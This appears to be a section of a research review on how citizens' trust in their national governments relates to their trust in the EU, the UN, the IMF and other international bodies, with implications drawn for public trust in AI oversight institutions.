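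They also tested the proxy hypothesis, but found that the link was no stronger among the less informed or among people with a strong national identity, for whom the nation state should be the natural point of reference. They concluded that trust in both levels of government probably has a common source, which they called a "trust syndrome" and thought might lie in personality, outlook on life or social standing.

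This conclusion is less firm than the 50-point gap. The 2009 Eurobarometer had no question about trust in other people, so nobody could check whether social trust was the common source. Knowledge was also measured largely by whether people said they had heard of the main EU institutions, and someone may have heard of the European Commission without knowing what it does. Such a rough measure makes a real difference between informed and uninformed people harder to detect.

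At the country level, Harteveld and colleagues agree with Muñoz and colleagues. With personal attitudes held constant, people trusted the EU more in countries that experts rated as more corrupt and in those with weaker economic growth. Harteveld and colleagues call this the "lifebuoy" effect. They also tested how much each country influenced the result. Malta, the smallest member state, had only about 500 respondents and scored 0.58 on a measure of influence for which values above 0.38 are a warning sign. When they removed Malta, the effects of corruption and growth shrank a little but did not disappear.

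### Suspecting the EU and turning to it anyway

Distrust of a national government is an indirect measure of how badly it governs, since people also distrust governments for other reasons, such as having voted for their opponents. Memoli and Pellegata (2014), in *Corruption and EU Institutions*, studied corruption itself, using a Eurobarometer survey from autumn 2009. They analysed Italians first, then southern Europeans, then citizens of all 27 member states at the time.

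Interviewers asked people whether there was corruption in their national institutions and in those of the EU. People who saw more corruption at home also tended to see more in the EU, with a correlation of 0.63 in Italy and 0.55 across all 27 countries. The proxy hypothesis predicts this, because few Europeans have ever dealt with an EU official and so judge the EU by their national institutions.

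In the same interview, interviewers then asked people which body they would trust most to provide a solution if they were a victim of corruption and wanted to complain. In Italy, in southern Europe and in the EU as a whole, people who saw more corruption at home were somewhat more likely to name the EU, even though these same people suspected it of being corrupt.

Compensation of this kind was rare. Only 10 per cent of EU citizens, and 8.5 per cent of Italians, named the EU institutions as the body they trusted most. The correlation between seeing corruption at home and choosing the EU was 0.07, so each explains about half a per cent of the variation in the other. Even a correlation this weak is statistically significant in a survey of this size. The results may understate confidence in the EU because respondents could name only one body, and someone who trusts the EU a good deal might still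 go to a local prosecutor first.

Personal experience of bribery gives compensation better support. Interviewers asked whether anyone had requested or expected a bribe from the person in the past year. People who said yes saw less corruption in EU institutions than others did and were more likely to choose the EU for their complaint. Memoli and Pellegata reason that officials from Brussels do not ask ordinary Italians for money, whereas policemen and local officials sometimes do. Someone who has paid a bribe knows which institution took it, while someone who only has a general sense that politics is corrupt may think the same of every institution. Because the answers about bribes report an event, they are also less affected by a habit of rating every institution poorly. If the nurse has seen a colleague take bribes from patients, she may think better of an outside regulator than would a neighbour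 who has simply stopped believing politicians.

The regional figures show that the differences between countries come from people's views of their national institutions. In northern Europe about 70 per cent of people saw corruption in those institutions, against about 90 per cent in the south and east. The share who saw corruption in EU institutions was about the same in all three regions. Northerners were therefore more likely to see corruption in EU institutions than in their own, while southerners and easterners were less likely to.

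Memoli and Pellegata suggest that people can think of the EU in two ways. If they see it as a bargain among national politicians, they will expect their own corrupt politicians to have spoiled it. If they see it as an impersonal body, such as the EU's Court of Justice, they can believe it is able to discipline those politicians. The survey did not ask which view people held, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

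Bauhr and Charron, in *The EU as a savior and a saint?*, found clearer signs of compensation when they asked about money. They designed their own survey for 15 member states about Cohesion Policy, which takes up roughly a third of the EU budget and aims to reduce economic differences between countries and regions. People who thought their domestic institutions performed badly were more likely to see the EU as a "savior" that would bring better public services and as a "saint" with less corruption and waste. These views shaped their support for redistribution within the EU.

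The "saint" half of this finding can be consistent with Memoli and Pellegata's results, in which respondents extended their suspicion to the EU, because people can think both levels are corrupt and still expect the EU to be less so. Memoli and Pellegata's first question asks for an opinion of the EU alone, while their question about complaints, like the idea of a saviour, invites a comparison. Compensation appears in answers that involve a comparison or a particular job.

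Self-interest could explain some of Bauhr and Charron's result, since Cohesion Policy sends most money to poorer countries, which on average are also more corrupt. It explains less of the difference between two people in the same town who differ only in how honest they think their officials are, because both stand to gain about equally from the same grants.

### What happened when trust fell

Trust in national governments fell sharply in much of Europe after the financial crisis began in 2007, and researchers could track the decline because the Eurobarometer survey measured trust twice a year.

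Armingeon and Ceka (2014) analysed 133 national surveys from 27 countries in *The loss of trust in the European Union during the great recession*. The EU and the International Monetary Fund had required several governments to cut spending in return for loans, and anger about this explained some of the fall in support for the EU. But trust in the national government remained the most important factor, and the number of people who had lost faith in both the EU and their national government rose noticeably.

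They also disagreed with Harteveld and colleagues about the effect of knowledge. The link between national and European trust was somewhat weaker among people who knew more about the EU, which supports the proxy hypothesis. Both groups analysed Eurobarometers from roughly the same years, so their disagreement suggests that the effect of knowledge is either small or sensitive to how researchers measure it.

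*Linking two levels of governance* (Talving and Vasilopoulou, 2021) combines 32 Eurobarometer surveys from 2004 to 2018, with 888,527 respondents from 28 countries, including the United Kingdom. In its basic model, the odds of trusting the EU are about eight times as high for people who trust their national government as for those who don't. The ratio is still between six and seven after controlling for age, gender, national identity, knowledge of the EU, economic expectations and distance from the prime minister's party on the left-right scale. Those extra questions were available in only 13 of the 32 surveys, and those 13 omit several of the worst crisis years.

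Talving and Vasilopoulou found that the link between trust in national government and trust in the EU grew stronger during the debt crisis, when people talked about the EU constantly. In 2012, people who trusted their government were 46 percentage points more likely to trust the EU than people who did not. The effect returned to its earlier level only in the last few years of the period. Harteveld (2013) had expected the opposite in the blog post *Fostering a European identity is unlikely to be a successful method*, reasoning that the more people talked about the EU, the more they would judge it separately from politics at home.

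The link between trust in government and trust in the EU grew most in Cyprus, Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Spain, which received European bailouts. Trusting the government made a difference of 37 points there in 2004 and 53 points in 2012. Elsewhere the effect stayed the same or weakened. If people turned to the EU when their own governments failed, this should have been easiest to see in these five countries, where governments were failing visibly and the EU was stepping in. But the EU was also setting the terms of the cuts that national ministers carried out. Talving and Vasilopoulou argue that people came to see the two levels as parts of one system and held both responsible.

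Their explanation also bears on the dispute about knowledge. In 2004 trust in the government made a difference of 45 points among people who knew little about the EU and 34 points among people who knew more. By 2013 the figures were 45 and 42. In quiet times, less informed people lean more heavily on their opinion of the government, as the proxy hypothesis predicts. During the crisis, well-informed people linked the national and EU levels almost as closely, which ignorance cannot explain. They may have been reasoning from something they knew, like the nurse who holds her government's choice of commissioner against the AI Office.

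The averages in the same data are also evidence against compensation as a response to bad times. Over the whole period, an average of 45.2 per cent of people trusted the EU and 34.2 per cent trusted their government, a gap of 11 points. In 2013, when both figures were at their lowest, 36.3 per cent trusted the EU and 27.8 per cent trusted their government, a gap of 8.5 points. Trust in the EU had fallen further below its average than trust in governments had.

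### Following the same Spaniards

The surveys described so far questioned different people each time. If trust in the Spanish government and trust in the EU both fall by ten points between two such surveys, the same people may have lost trust in both, or some may have lost trust in the government and others in the EU. Only a panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly, can show how a person's opinion of the EU changes when they lose trust in their government.

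In *Congruence, national context and trust in European institutions*, Mariano Torcal and Pablo Christmann combined 28 Eurobarometers from 1999 to 2015 with a panel survey from Spain, where a deep recession and a political crisis arrived together. They found that Spaniards who grew more distrustful of their national institutions extended that distrust to the EU. The effect came mainly from people's opinion of the national government and was stronger during recession and political crisis.

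A panel follows the same people over time, so it can deal with an objection to all the other studies, that social trust or people's habits in filling in questionnaires might explain why trust in national and EU institutions goes together. These traits change slowly, so although they can explain why one Spaniard trusts both Madrid and Brussels more than another does, they can't easily explain why the same Spaniard trusts both less than she did a few years before. Harteveld and colleagues' "trust syndrome" may well account for much of the difference between people, but the Spanish evidence suggests that something else is also going on, and the proxy hypothesis is the simplest candidate. If Spaniards had mainly been benchmarking, their trust in the EU should have risen as their trust in national institutions fell, but it fell too.

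A remaining weakness is that a recession may have made the same people angry with both their national government and the EU, each for its own part in it, without any distrust passing from one to the other. Spain was one of the five bailout countries, so its citizens had reasons to blame Brussels directly. Trust in the two might diverge more easily in a country where the government loses trust over an affair unrelated to the EU.

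Torcal and Christmann also found that a good opinion of the EU's own performance partly protected trust in the EU from the effects of distrust in the national government. People can form such an opinion without knowing much, but they need to have seen the EU do something. A new or invisible institution lacks this protection, and none of the AI bodies, except possibly the AI Office, has had time to build it up.

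### Influence in both directions

Nearly all of this research assumes that opinions of national institutions influence opinions of European ones. In *Trust spillovers among national and European institutions*, Dominioni, Quintavalla and Romano (2020) also allowed for influence in the other direction. They used 31 Eurobarometer surveys from 2000 to 2015, covering the 15 countries that were already EU members in 2000, to study trust in the national parliament, the European Parliament, the European Commission and the European Central Bank.

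Their method comes from the equations biologists use to describe species that eat one another or compete for the same food. Each institution has a share of the public's trust, and the equations describe how a change in one share affects the growth of the others. The researchers fit the equations to each country's data to see whether each influence is positive or negative. For example, the national parliament's influence on the European Parliament is congruent if more trust in the former goes with growing trust in the latter, and compensatory if it goes with shrinking trust.

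Dominioni and colleagues found that the effect of national trust on EU trust and the effect of EU trust on national trust almost always had opposite signs. For the Commission and the European Parliament, this was true in roughly 440 of the 465 years studied, or about 95 per cent, counting each country and each pair of institutions separately. In Denmark after 2012, for example, more trust in the Danish parliament raised trust in the European Parliament, but more trust in the European Parliament lowered trust in the Danish one. Spain had the same pattern with the Commission between 2009 and 2014, which is consistent with the Spanish panel's finding that falling trust in national institutions lowers trust in the EU.

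The effects also changed sign over time. In some years, national trust had a negative effect on trust in the EU, so a loss of trust in national institutions went with a gain for the EU. In Belgium from 2008 to 2012, a gain in trust for either the national or the European Parliament went with a loss for the other. This would help explain why researchers who sampled different years reached different conclusions.

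Dominioni and colleagues suggest that whether trust in the EU rises or falls with trust in national government depends on which issues people are talking about, but their suggestions conflict. They think a prominent issue such as corruption may prompt people to compare the two levels, which leads to compensation. They also think that when national issues dominate, people rely more on national politics to judge the EU, which leads to congruence. Corruption at home is a national issue, so a bribery scandal could lead to either compensation or congruence.

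A further weakness of the method is that Dominioni and colleagues divide the percentage of people who trust an institution by the sum of the percentages for all four institutions. In their illustration, 30 per cent of Austrians trust the national parliament, 20 per cent the European Parliament, and 50 per cent each the Commission and the Central Bank, so the national parliament's share is 30 / 150, or 20 per cent. If trust in the Central Bank then rose to 70 per cent and nothing else changed, the national parliament's share would fall to 30 / 170, or 17.6 per cent, although 30 per cent of Austrians would still trust it. Because the shares must add up to 100 per cent, a rise in one institution's share always lowers the combined share of the others, so some of the apparent compensation must come from the arithmetic.

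The data are also national averages, with 31 observations for each institution in each country, and the researchers do not claim to have identified causes. Their study is good evidence that the relationship is unstable over time, but weak evidence about what an individual Dane does after losing faith in the Danish parliament.

### Where people trust the EU more than their own government

Compensation looks strongest when measured by the gap between trust in the EU and trust in national institutions. Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *The Scale of Trust* (2022) reports the average gap, in percentage points, in Eurobarometer surveys from 2013 to 2020. A positive number means that more people trust the EU than national institutions.

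| Country or group | Trust gap, 2013 to 2020 |
|---|---|
| Poland, Romania, Bulgaria and Lithuania (average) | +26 |
| Italy | +12.2 |
| Czech Republic | +11.3 |
| Hungary | +9.0 |
| France | +8.3 |
| Denmark | −3.4 |
| Northern countries (average) | −8.7 |
| Sweden | −14.4 |

The gap between trust in the EU and trust in the national government tends to be larger where the quality of government is lower, and it is largest in Bulgaria. A large gap can come from high trust in the EU or low trust in the national government. For example, if half the people in each of two countries trust the EU, but 25 per cent trust the government in one and 60 per cent in the other, the gaps are +25 and −10, although the EU is equally popular in both. This is close to what happens in Europe. The Groupe d'études géopolitiques points out that people in the north often trust the EU more than people in the south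 do, and that the negative gaps in the north reflect how well northerners think of their own institutions.

A large gap between trust in the EU and trust in the national government can occur where most people trust neither, so the gap is a poor guide to how many people will trust the EU. In statistical models, the Groupe d'études géopolitiques found that a gloomy political or economic outlook at home raises trust in the EU relative to the national government. The group is more cautious about trust in the EU itself, which it thinks such an outlook raises only in some circumstances.

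People who distrust their national government may also turn to local government. Across the EU, local and regional institutions were trusted by 15 points more than national ones, and they were not trusted less in any member state. In France the gap was almost 32 points, while the EU's advantage over national institutions was 8 points. French people who distrust their national government are more likely to turn to local government than to the EU. But local government is hardly an option for overseeing AI, since no town council can test an advanced model, so more of the people looking for an alternative might turn to international bodies.

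In a 2026 survey that Euronews (2026) analysed, Europeans still trusted the EU more than their national governments on average. On a scale from 0 to 10, average trust was 4.5 for the EU, 3.6 for national governments and 4.8 for local institutions, all below the midpoint.

The European Commission's *Standard Eurobarometer 105* (2026), the latest round of the survey, is based on 26,415 interviews conducted between 12 March and 5 April. In its July analysis of Eurobarometer trends, the Jacques Delors Institute (2026), a think tank on European affairs, finds that trust in the EU has risen 11 points over the long run. Belief that the EU takes proper account of the interests of one's own country has risen 23 points. The institute sees European feeling strengthening at a time of threats and uncertainty. If so, opinions of the EU can improve for reasons that have little to do with the honesty of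 national ministers.

The highest and lowest countries in Euronews's ranking fit the theory of compensation badly. Denmark, Malta and Hungary were among those that trusted the EU most, and France and Greece trusted it least. The French have distrusted their national institutions for years, so the theory predicts that they would turn to the EU. Danes think well of their own government, and in 2009 Harteveld and colleagues found that they trusted their national institutions but were not especially keen on the EU. Danes have since moved close to the top of the ranking without any collapse of government at home. They may have come to want help with problems too large for Denmark.

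## Surveys of trust in global and regional organisations

The EU is an unusual test case for bodies such as the UN's scientific panel on AI. It passes laws, pays farmers and builds roads, and its members are rich by world standards. The Panel has no money to spend, and the people who might trust or distrust it include Nigerians, Russians and Bangladeshis. The UN, the IMF and regional organisations outside Europe are closer comparisons, but there are fewer surveys about them and many are old.

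### Corruption and trust in the United Nations

Between 1995 and 1997, interviewers for the World Values Survey asked people how much confidence they had in the UN and how many public officials in their country took bribes, from almost none to almost all. Torgler (2007), in *Trust in International Organizations*, used the answers from 38 countries to test whether people who see corruption at home compensate by trusting the UN more. He expected this in badly governed states, where people may hope that an outside body will solve their problems. In rich democracies, where people have other ways to complain, he expected those who saw more corruption to trust the UN less.

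The answers about the UN run from "none at all" to "a great deal", and nobody knows how far apart the steps are. Torgler therefore used an ordered probit model, which assumes that each person has a hidden level of trust and gives the next answer up when that level passes a threshold. In simplified form:

Hidden trust in the UN = *b* × perceived corruption + confidence in national institutions + other characteristics + chance

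The chance part has a standard deviation of 1, so if *b* is 0.064, seeing corruption as one step more widespread raises a person's hidden trust by 0.064 standard deviations. Torgler estimated *b* separately for four groups of countries.

| Group | Countries | *b* for perceived corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Western countries | Australia, Finland, Norway, Spain, Switzerland, United States, western Germany, eastern Germany | −0.043 |
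| Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union | Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Bosnia-Herzegovina, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Georgia, Latvia, Lithuania, Macedonia, Moldova, Russia, Serbia, Slovenia, Ukraine | +0.064 |
| Latin America | Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Peru, Uruguay, Venezuela | +0.031 |
| Asia | Bangladesh, China, India, Philippines, South Korea, Taiwan | +0.007 |

Nigeria is the remaining country of the 38 and the only one in Africa, and Torgler made no separate estimate for it. He lists China among the countries he left out because of missing answers, so it is unclear whether the Asian figure includes China.

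Torgler concluded that perceived corruption lowers trust in the UN in developed countries and raises it in developing and transition countries. The evidence that it raises trust comes mostly from the former communist states. The estimate for Latin America is only weakly significant, and the one for Asia is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The effect is also small. In the Eastern European group, one step less confidence in the courts, the government, parliament and political parties together lowers hidden trust in the UN by 0.49. If a Bulgarian in 1996 thought corruption was one step more widespread than her neighbour did, and had one step less confidence in all four institutions as a result, her trust in the UN would rise by 0.064 because of the first difference and fall by 0.49 because of the second, leaving it lower than his.

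Torgler's positive figure therefore describes people who see more corruption but have the same confidence in national institutions as others. Seeing corruption usually lowers that confidence. Across all 38 countries, comparing people only with others in their own country, Torgler found that each one-step increase in perceived corruption lowered trust in the UN by 0.115. Once he held confidence in national institutions constant, the effect was 0.002, which is close to zero. He reported no regional estimates without that adjustment.

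Torgler's regional figures may also mix differences between people with differences between countries. When he gave each country its own starting level, as Muñoz and colleagues did for the European Parliament, and held confidence in national institutions constant, perceived corruption had no effect. When he replaced the countries with broad regions, the effect rose to 0.025 and became statistically significant. His table for the four groups lists no country starting levels, so part of the 0.064 could come from people in the more corrupt post-communist states trusting the UN more than people in the cleaner ones, regardless of how much corruption each person perceived.

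Torgler's regional averages resemble the European pattern between countries. Among people with similar opinions of their own institutions, those in Western countries trusted the UN least. The chance of having "a great deal" of confidence in it was about 3 percentage points higher in the post-communist countries than in the West, 5 points higher in Latin America, 10 points higher in Asia and 14 points higher in Nigeria. Benchmarking could explain this, but the UN also does far more in poor countries than in Norway, through vaccination, food aid and refugee camps. In the 1990s it had troops in several parts of the former Yugoslavia and imposed sanctions on Serbia, so some people in the post-communist group had seen the UN at work.

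### Bribes and the lenders in Africa

African surveys from a few years later suggest the opposite. In 2002 and 2003, interviewers for the Afrobarometer public opinion survey asked people to rate how well the IMF and the World Bank did their jobs, on a scale from 0 to 10. They also asked how often in the past year people had paid a bribe, given a gift or done a favour to get a document, a school place or a household service, or to avoid trouble with the police. Breen and Gillanders analysed the answers from 15 sub-Saharan countries in *Political Trust, Corruption, and Ratings of the IMF and the World Bank*.

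The bribery scale adds up people's answers about paying bribes and runs from 0 to 15. The trust scale adds up their answers about seven national institutions, such as the courts and the police, and runs from 0 to 21. Within the same country, people rated the IMF and the World Bank about 0.07 points lower for each extra point on the bribery scale, and higher by about the same amount for each extra point on the trust scale. Someone who had often paid bribes for two different services would score 6 on the bribery scale and rate the IMF about 0.4 points lower than a compatriot who had paid none. The average rating was 6.3 for the IMF and 6.6 for the World Bank.

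Breen and Gillanders held trust in national institutions constant when they measured the effect of bribery, just as Torgler did for perceived corruption. Bribery therefore lowered ratings of the two lenders even among people who trusted their government equally. The ratings fit Breen and Gillanders's idea that people whose own public institutions have failed them expect international ones to fail too, rather than their other idea, that Africans might see the lenders as standing above corrupt national institutions.

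This conflicts with what Memoli and Pellegata found in Europe, where people who had been asked for a bribe rated EU institutions more highly. One possible reason is that the World Bank and the IMF lend mostly to governments. A Malawian who has to bribe an official in a clinic built with a World Bank loan may blame the Bank for giving the money to the wrong people. An AI body that left inspections to national ministries could attract the same blame. The questions also differed, since the Europeans were judging the EU's honesty and the Africans were judging how well the lenders worked.

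The finding is weaker for the World Bank than for the IMF, since in some of Breen and Gillanders' checks the effect of bribery on the Bank's rating was significant only at a loose threshold. They also calculated that differences between countries explain 3.45 per cent of the variation in ratings of the IMF, although they warn against relying on such models with so few countries. If the figure is roughly right, living in a more corrupt African country does little to raise or lower a person's rating of the IMF.

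### Congruence outside Europe

Most other research outside Europe has found that individuals who trust their national institutions more also tend to trust international ones more. In *Citizens, Elites, and the Legitimacy of Global Governance*, Dellmuth, Scholte and colleagues (2022) review studies of bodies as different as the International Criminal Court (ICC) and the World Trade Organization (WTO), and conclude that trust in national institutions is usually the strongest predictor of trust in the international body.

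The political scientist Bernd Schlipphak used surveys from 2009 to test whether economic gains, cultural attitudes or trust in domestic institutions best explained support for the African Union and the Union of South American Nations (UNASUR). Trust in domestic institutions had the strongest effect in both regions. People in the highest category of trust were about twice as likely as those in the lowest to view their regional body favourably.

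Dellmuth and Tallberg found a similar result for the UN, using World Values Survey data from 26 countries from 1999 to 2001. Each additional unit on their index of confidence in domestic institutions was associated with up to 71 per cent higher odds of greater confidence in the UN. An increase of that size would turn a 50 per cent chance of giving a higher answer into about 63 per cent.

East Africans have considered going beyond cooperation and merging their states into a political federation. An Afrobarometer policy paper on two of the countries involved found more support for the federation among people who trusted political institutions. It found less among people who saw a lot of corruption, even though a federation could have offered them a larger replacement for their government. Sizeable minorities in both countries thought it would weaken the fight against corruption.

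Dellmuth, Scholte and colleagues made their own comparison using World Values Survey interviews from 2017 to 2019 in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States. People rated their confidence in their government and in the ICC, the IMF, the UN, the World Bank, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the WTO, from 0 (none) to 3 (a great deal). The last two columns of the table show how much higher confidence in the international bodies is for each extra point of confidence in the government, after adjusting for education, political values, identity and several other characteristics.

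| Country | Average confidence in the government | Rise in confidence in the six bodies | Rise in confidence in the UN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Germany | 1.38 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Philippines | 2.15 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Russia | 1.52 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| United States | 1.13 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Of the five countries, Brazil has the strongest positive link between confidence in the national government and confidence in the six international bodies. A Brazilian with a great deal of confidence in the government would rate the bodies about 1.2 points higher on average than a Brazilian with none. Brazilians had the least confidence in their government, so the opposite pattern, in which people who distrust their government trust international bodies more, should have been easiest to find there.

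The country averages are less orderly. Russians had the least confidence in the six bodies, at 1.05, although they rated their own government second highest of the five countries. Filipinos gave the highest ratings to both their government and the six bodies. Brazilians rated their government at 0.71 and the six bodies above the Russian average of 1.05. The trust gap is clearly positive in Brazil and negative in Russia and the Philippines, but five countries are far too few to establish a pattern.

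In the five countries combined, each additional point of confidence in the government goes with a similar increase in confidence in each of the six bodies, from 0.19 points for the WHO to 0.24 for the UN. People seem to carry over about the same amount of trust or distrust to a war crimes court as to a trade organisation, although the two do entirely different work. There is no obvious reason why they would treat an AI agency differently.

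Officials may not notice how much less the public trusts these organisations than they do. In *The Elite–Citizen Gap in International Organization Legitimacy*, Dellmuth, Scholte and colleagues (2021) interviewed 599 politicians, civil servants, business people, journalists, researchers and civil society leaders in the same five countries. On average they rated the six bodies at 1.8, compared with 1.4 for the public, and the difference was largest for the UN. They also had more confidence than the public in their national governments, by a similar margin. The sample was not representative of all elites, but diplomats who negotiate over AI probably belong to the more trusting group.

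### Why the United States differs

Among Americans, confidence in the government had practically no effect on confidence in the UN. In a survey Dellmuth and Tallberg ran a few years earlier, in December 2014 and January 2015, Americans with more confidence in the government also had clearly more confidence in the UN, the IMF and the WTO. Between the two surveys, the presidency passed from Barack Obama, who generally supported international organisations, to Donald Trump, who often attacked them.

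This is what the cueing hypothesis predicts when a hostile government takes over. In the later survey, political values mattered more in the United States than in any of the other four countries. Left-wing and socially liberal Americans had more confidence in all or nearly all of the six bodies. The two surveys used different scales and statistical controls, so the change may be smaller than it looks. But the controls do not fully explain it, because a simple comparison in the later survey also shows no positive link.

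The Philippines is a counterexample to the cueing hypothesis. During the same period, its government announced that it would leave the ICC, which was looking into killings in the president's campaign against drugs. Under the hypothesis, Filipinos who trusted the government should have turned against the court. Instead, their confidence in the court was 0.2 points higher for each additional point of confidence in the government, though this was the weakest association among the six bodies. Perhaps they paid little attention to what the president said about the court, or did not connect it with a survey question about confidence.

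The two cases suggest that a hostile government can break the usual link between trust in government and trust in international organisations, but not by hostility alone. American parties had argued about the UN for decades, so voters knew which side they were on. Few governments have made AI oversight a partisan issue in this way, and in most countries the link will probably be closer to that in Brazil or Germany than in the United States.

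### How much social trust explains

Dellmuth and Tallberg designed their 2014 to 2015 survey to find out how much of the link between confidence in national governments and confidence in international organisations comes from social trust. The polling company YouGov questioned about 650 people online in each of Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated their confidence in their government, the IMF, the UN and the WTO from 0 to 10, and those in Germany and the United Kingdom also rated the EU. They answered the usual question about social trust on the same scale.

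Dellmuth and Tallberg used structural equation modelling, which estimates several connected relationships at once. Leaving out the other characteristics they allowed for, they had two equations:

Confidence in the government = *a* × social trust

Confidence in an international body = *b* × confidence in the government + *c* × social trust

In this model, social trust can raise confidence in the UN directly, through *c*, and indirectly, by raising confidence in the government, which in turn raises confidence in the UN. The indirect effect is *a* × *b*.

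For the three countries together, Dellmuth and Tallberg estimated *b* at 0.39 and *a* and *c* at close to 0.15 each. The indirect effect is then about 0.06, the direct effect 0.15 and the total 0.21. By their estimate, about 30 per cent of the influence of social trust passes through confidence in the government. The share was 70 per cent in the United States, 51 per cent in Germany and only 6 per cent in the United Kingdom, where an unpopular coalition was in office and even trusting people had little confidence in it.

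They concluded that social trust accounts for a considerable part of the link between national and international confidence. Their numbers support a smaller role, because the 30 per cent is a share of the influence of social trust, not of the link. The figure of 0.39 for *b* already holds social trust constant. If social trust and confidence in the government vary by about the same amount across people, ignoring social trust would raise *b* by only *a* × *c*, or about 0.02, to 0.41, so social trust would explain about a twentieth of the link. A single question is a crude measure of social trust, and a better one would explain more, but it would have to be much better to explain most of the link.

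The Pew Research Center surveyed 14 advanced economies by telephone in the summer of 2020. In every country, people who said most people can be trusted were more likely than others to view the UN and the EU favourably. In Germany, 70 per cent of trusting people had a favourable view of the UN, compared with 48 per cent of distrustful people. Pew did not adjust for other differences between the two groups, such as education or income, which may explain part of the gap.

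The pattern is less reliable elsewhere. After controlling for confidence in national institutions, Torgler found that people who trusted others were more likely to trust the UN in Western countries and Eastern Europe, but less likely to in Latin America and Asia. People may also interpret the question about trusting "most people" differently. Someone who lives among relatives in a village may think of them, in which case her answer is weak evidence of how she regards international officials.

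Dellmuth and Tallberg also found some support for the idea that good government makes people more trusting, since Germans and Britons who were satisfied with their government's performance trusted other people more.

### Whether ignorance strengthens the link

Dellmuth and Tallberg also tested the proxy hypothesis by checking whether the link, *b*, was larger among people who seldom discussed politics with friends or followed the news. It was not larger in any of the three countries or in all three combined. They repeated the test with World Values Survey data on the UN from 47 countries and found some differences, but they were extremely small.

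This is considerable evidence against the usual form of the proxy hypothesis, and it agrees with what Harteveld and colleagues found for the EU. It is less decisive about people who know nothing of a particular body, because someone who discusses politics every day may still not know what the WTO does. Talving and Vasilopoulou asked about the EU specifically and did find a stronger link among less informed people in quiet years.

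Schooling seems to make a difference in Africa too. Breen and Gillanders found that paying bribes lowered ratings of the IMF and the World Bank less among more educated people. They suggest that better informed people may be less likely to judge international institutions by their national ones, as the proxy hypothesis says people do. But education does more than inform people, and educated Africans may also have jobs where they see what the lenders do.

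These calculations leave out many of the people with the least information, because researchers drop respondents who give no opinion. The link they measure therefore applies to those who felt able to answer. In the African survey, 52 per cent of respondents had no opinion of the IMF and 46 per cent had none of the World Bank. Women, rural people and people with little schooling were the most likely to have no opinion. In the richer countries that Dellmuth and Tallberg surveyed, about 8 per cent gave no answer about the UN and 23 per cent gave none about the IMF or the WTO.

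Whether pollsters offer "don't know" as an answer matters for a body as new as the UN's AI panel. Much of the public will probably choose that option if it is available, and otherwise many people will have to base their answer on a proxy.

Being better known may also help an international body gain trust. Hessami (2011), in *What Determines Trust in International Organizations?*, used a 2001 Eurobarometer survey of the 15 countries then in the EU, which asked people whom they trusted to bring the effects of globalisation under control. People were more likely to trust the WTO if they had heard more about it, thought it was democratic, or thought the EU was well represented in it. Trusting people may be more willing to read about such organisations, so the effect of information could be smaller than it appears. The finding about representation fits developing countries' complaints that others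 write the rules on AI.

### Answering habits and fear

Answering habits may inflate the link in the World Values Survey, as they may in the Eurobarometer, because its interviewers also read out the institutions in a single list. But habit cannot be the whole explanation. Americans presumably have the same habits as anyone else, yet the link almost disappeared among them in the later survey. They answered that survey online, whereas interviewers questioned most people in the other four countries in person, and people may agree more readily with someone sitting in front of them. But Dellmuth and Tallberg's earlier survey was also online, and they found a clear link among Americans.

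Fear may have led some respondents who distrusted their government to say they had confidence in it, and this is harder to rule out. The classification used by Dellmuth, Scholte and colleagues listed both Russia and the Philippines as electoral autocracies at the time of the 2017 to 2019 surveys. Torgler's sample included Belarus and Azerbaijan, where people also had reason to be careful about what they said.

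A respondent who is afraid to criticise her government may say she trusts it when she doesn't. If she then answers honestly about the UN, the link between trust in government and trust in the UN looks weaker than it is. If she gives safe answers throughout, the link may look stronger. Where the government is openly hostile to an international body, the safe answer may be to express distrust of that body, which could partly explain low Russian confidence in the six organisations.

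Fear affects comparisons between countries more directly. It raises reported trust in the government more than reported trust in the UN, so the gap between the two will look smaller in an autocracy than it really is. A badly governed country whose citizens are afraid to say so can then appear to contradict compensation, because they report being satisfied. Brazil's low figure for its government is easier to believe than Russia's higher one, partly because Brazilians risked little by giving it.

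None of these surveys was done after the summer of 2020, which limits how far their averages apply today. Since then, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the war in Gaza have shown how little the UN Security Council can do when its permanent members disagree, and average confidence in the UN may have changed a good deal. The link between individuals' trust in national and international institutions is probably more durable, since researchers found it in most places over more than twenty years, but the American case shows that it can also change with the government.

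## Experiments on cues, comparisons and the design of institutions

Surveys can show that Bulgarians who distrust their government also tend to distrust the EU, but not whether one attitude causes the other. Experiments avoid this problem by giving one group in a sample a piece of information and then asking everyone the same question. Because the groups are chosen at random, they should have similar levels of social trust and similar habits in filling in questionnaires. If their answers differ, the information is probably the reason.

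The effects in these experiments are usually small, and researchers measure them within minutes. Someone who has read one sentence about the UN may forget it by the evening. In real life she may hear the same message for years, but she will also hear people contradict it.

### Who can change people's minds

*Communication by Global Elites* (Dellmuth and Tallberg 2023) describes an experiment on how praise and criticism affect confidence in international organisations. Nearly 10,000 people in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States took part in January 2015. A control group rated its confidence in the UN, the IMF, the WTO and either the EU or NAFTA, the North American trade agreement, from 0 to 10. Everyone else first read a sentence in which civil society groups, the respondent's own government or the organisation itself praised or criticised how democratic the organisation was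 or how well it solved problems. In one version, the organisation admitted to being highly undemocratic.

Praise raised confidence in an organisation by 0.24 points on average, and criticism lowered it by 0.28. Praise from civil society groups raised it by 0.36, and governments were about as persuasive. Organisations that praised themselves saw no significant gain in the combined sample, but confidence in them fell when they admitted to faults. Messages about democracy and about solving problems worked equally well.

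Dellmuth and Tallberg conclude that critics of international organisations have an easier task than defenders, but their results give this little support. The average effect was only slightly larger for criticism (0.28) than for praise (0.24). Their significance test compares people who read praise with people who read criticism, so it shows that the two move opinion in opposite directions, but not that criticism moves it further. Praise had the larger effect when it came from civil society groups or governments. Criticism had the larger average effect because people believed international organisations that criticised themselves and ignored those that praised themselves, and real organisations rarely describe themselves as highly undemocratic.

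The results also differed between countries. The table lists the speakers whose messages had a statistically significant effect.

| Country | Praise raised confidence when it came from | Criticism lowered confidence when it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | nobody | civil society groups, the government, the organisation |
| United Kingdom | civil society groups, the government, the organisation | the government, the organisation |
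| United States | civil society groups | the organisation |

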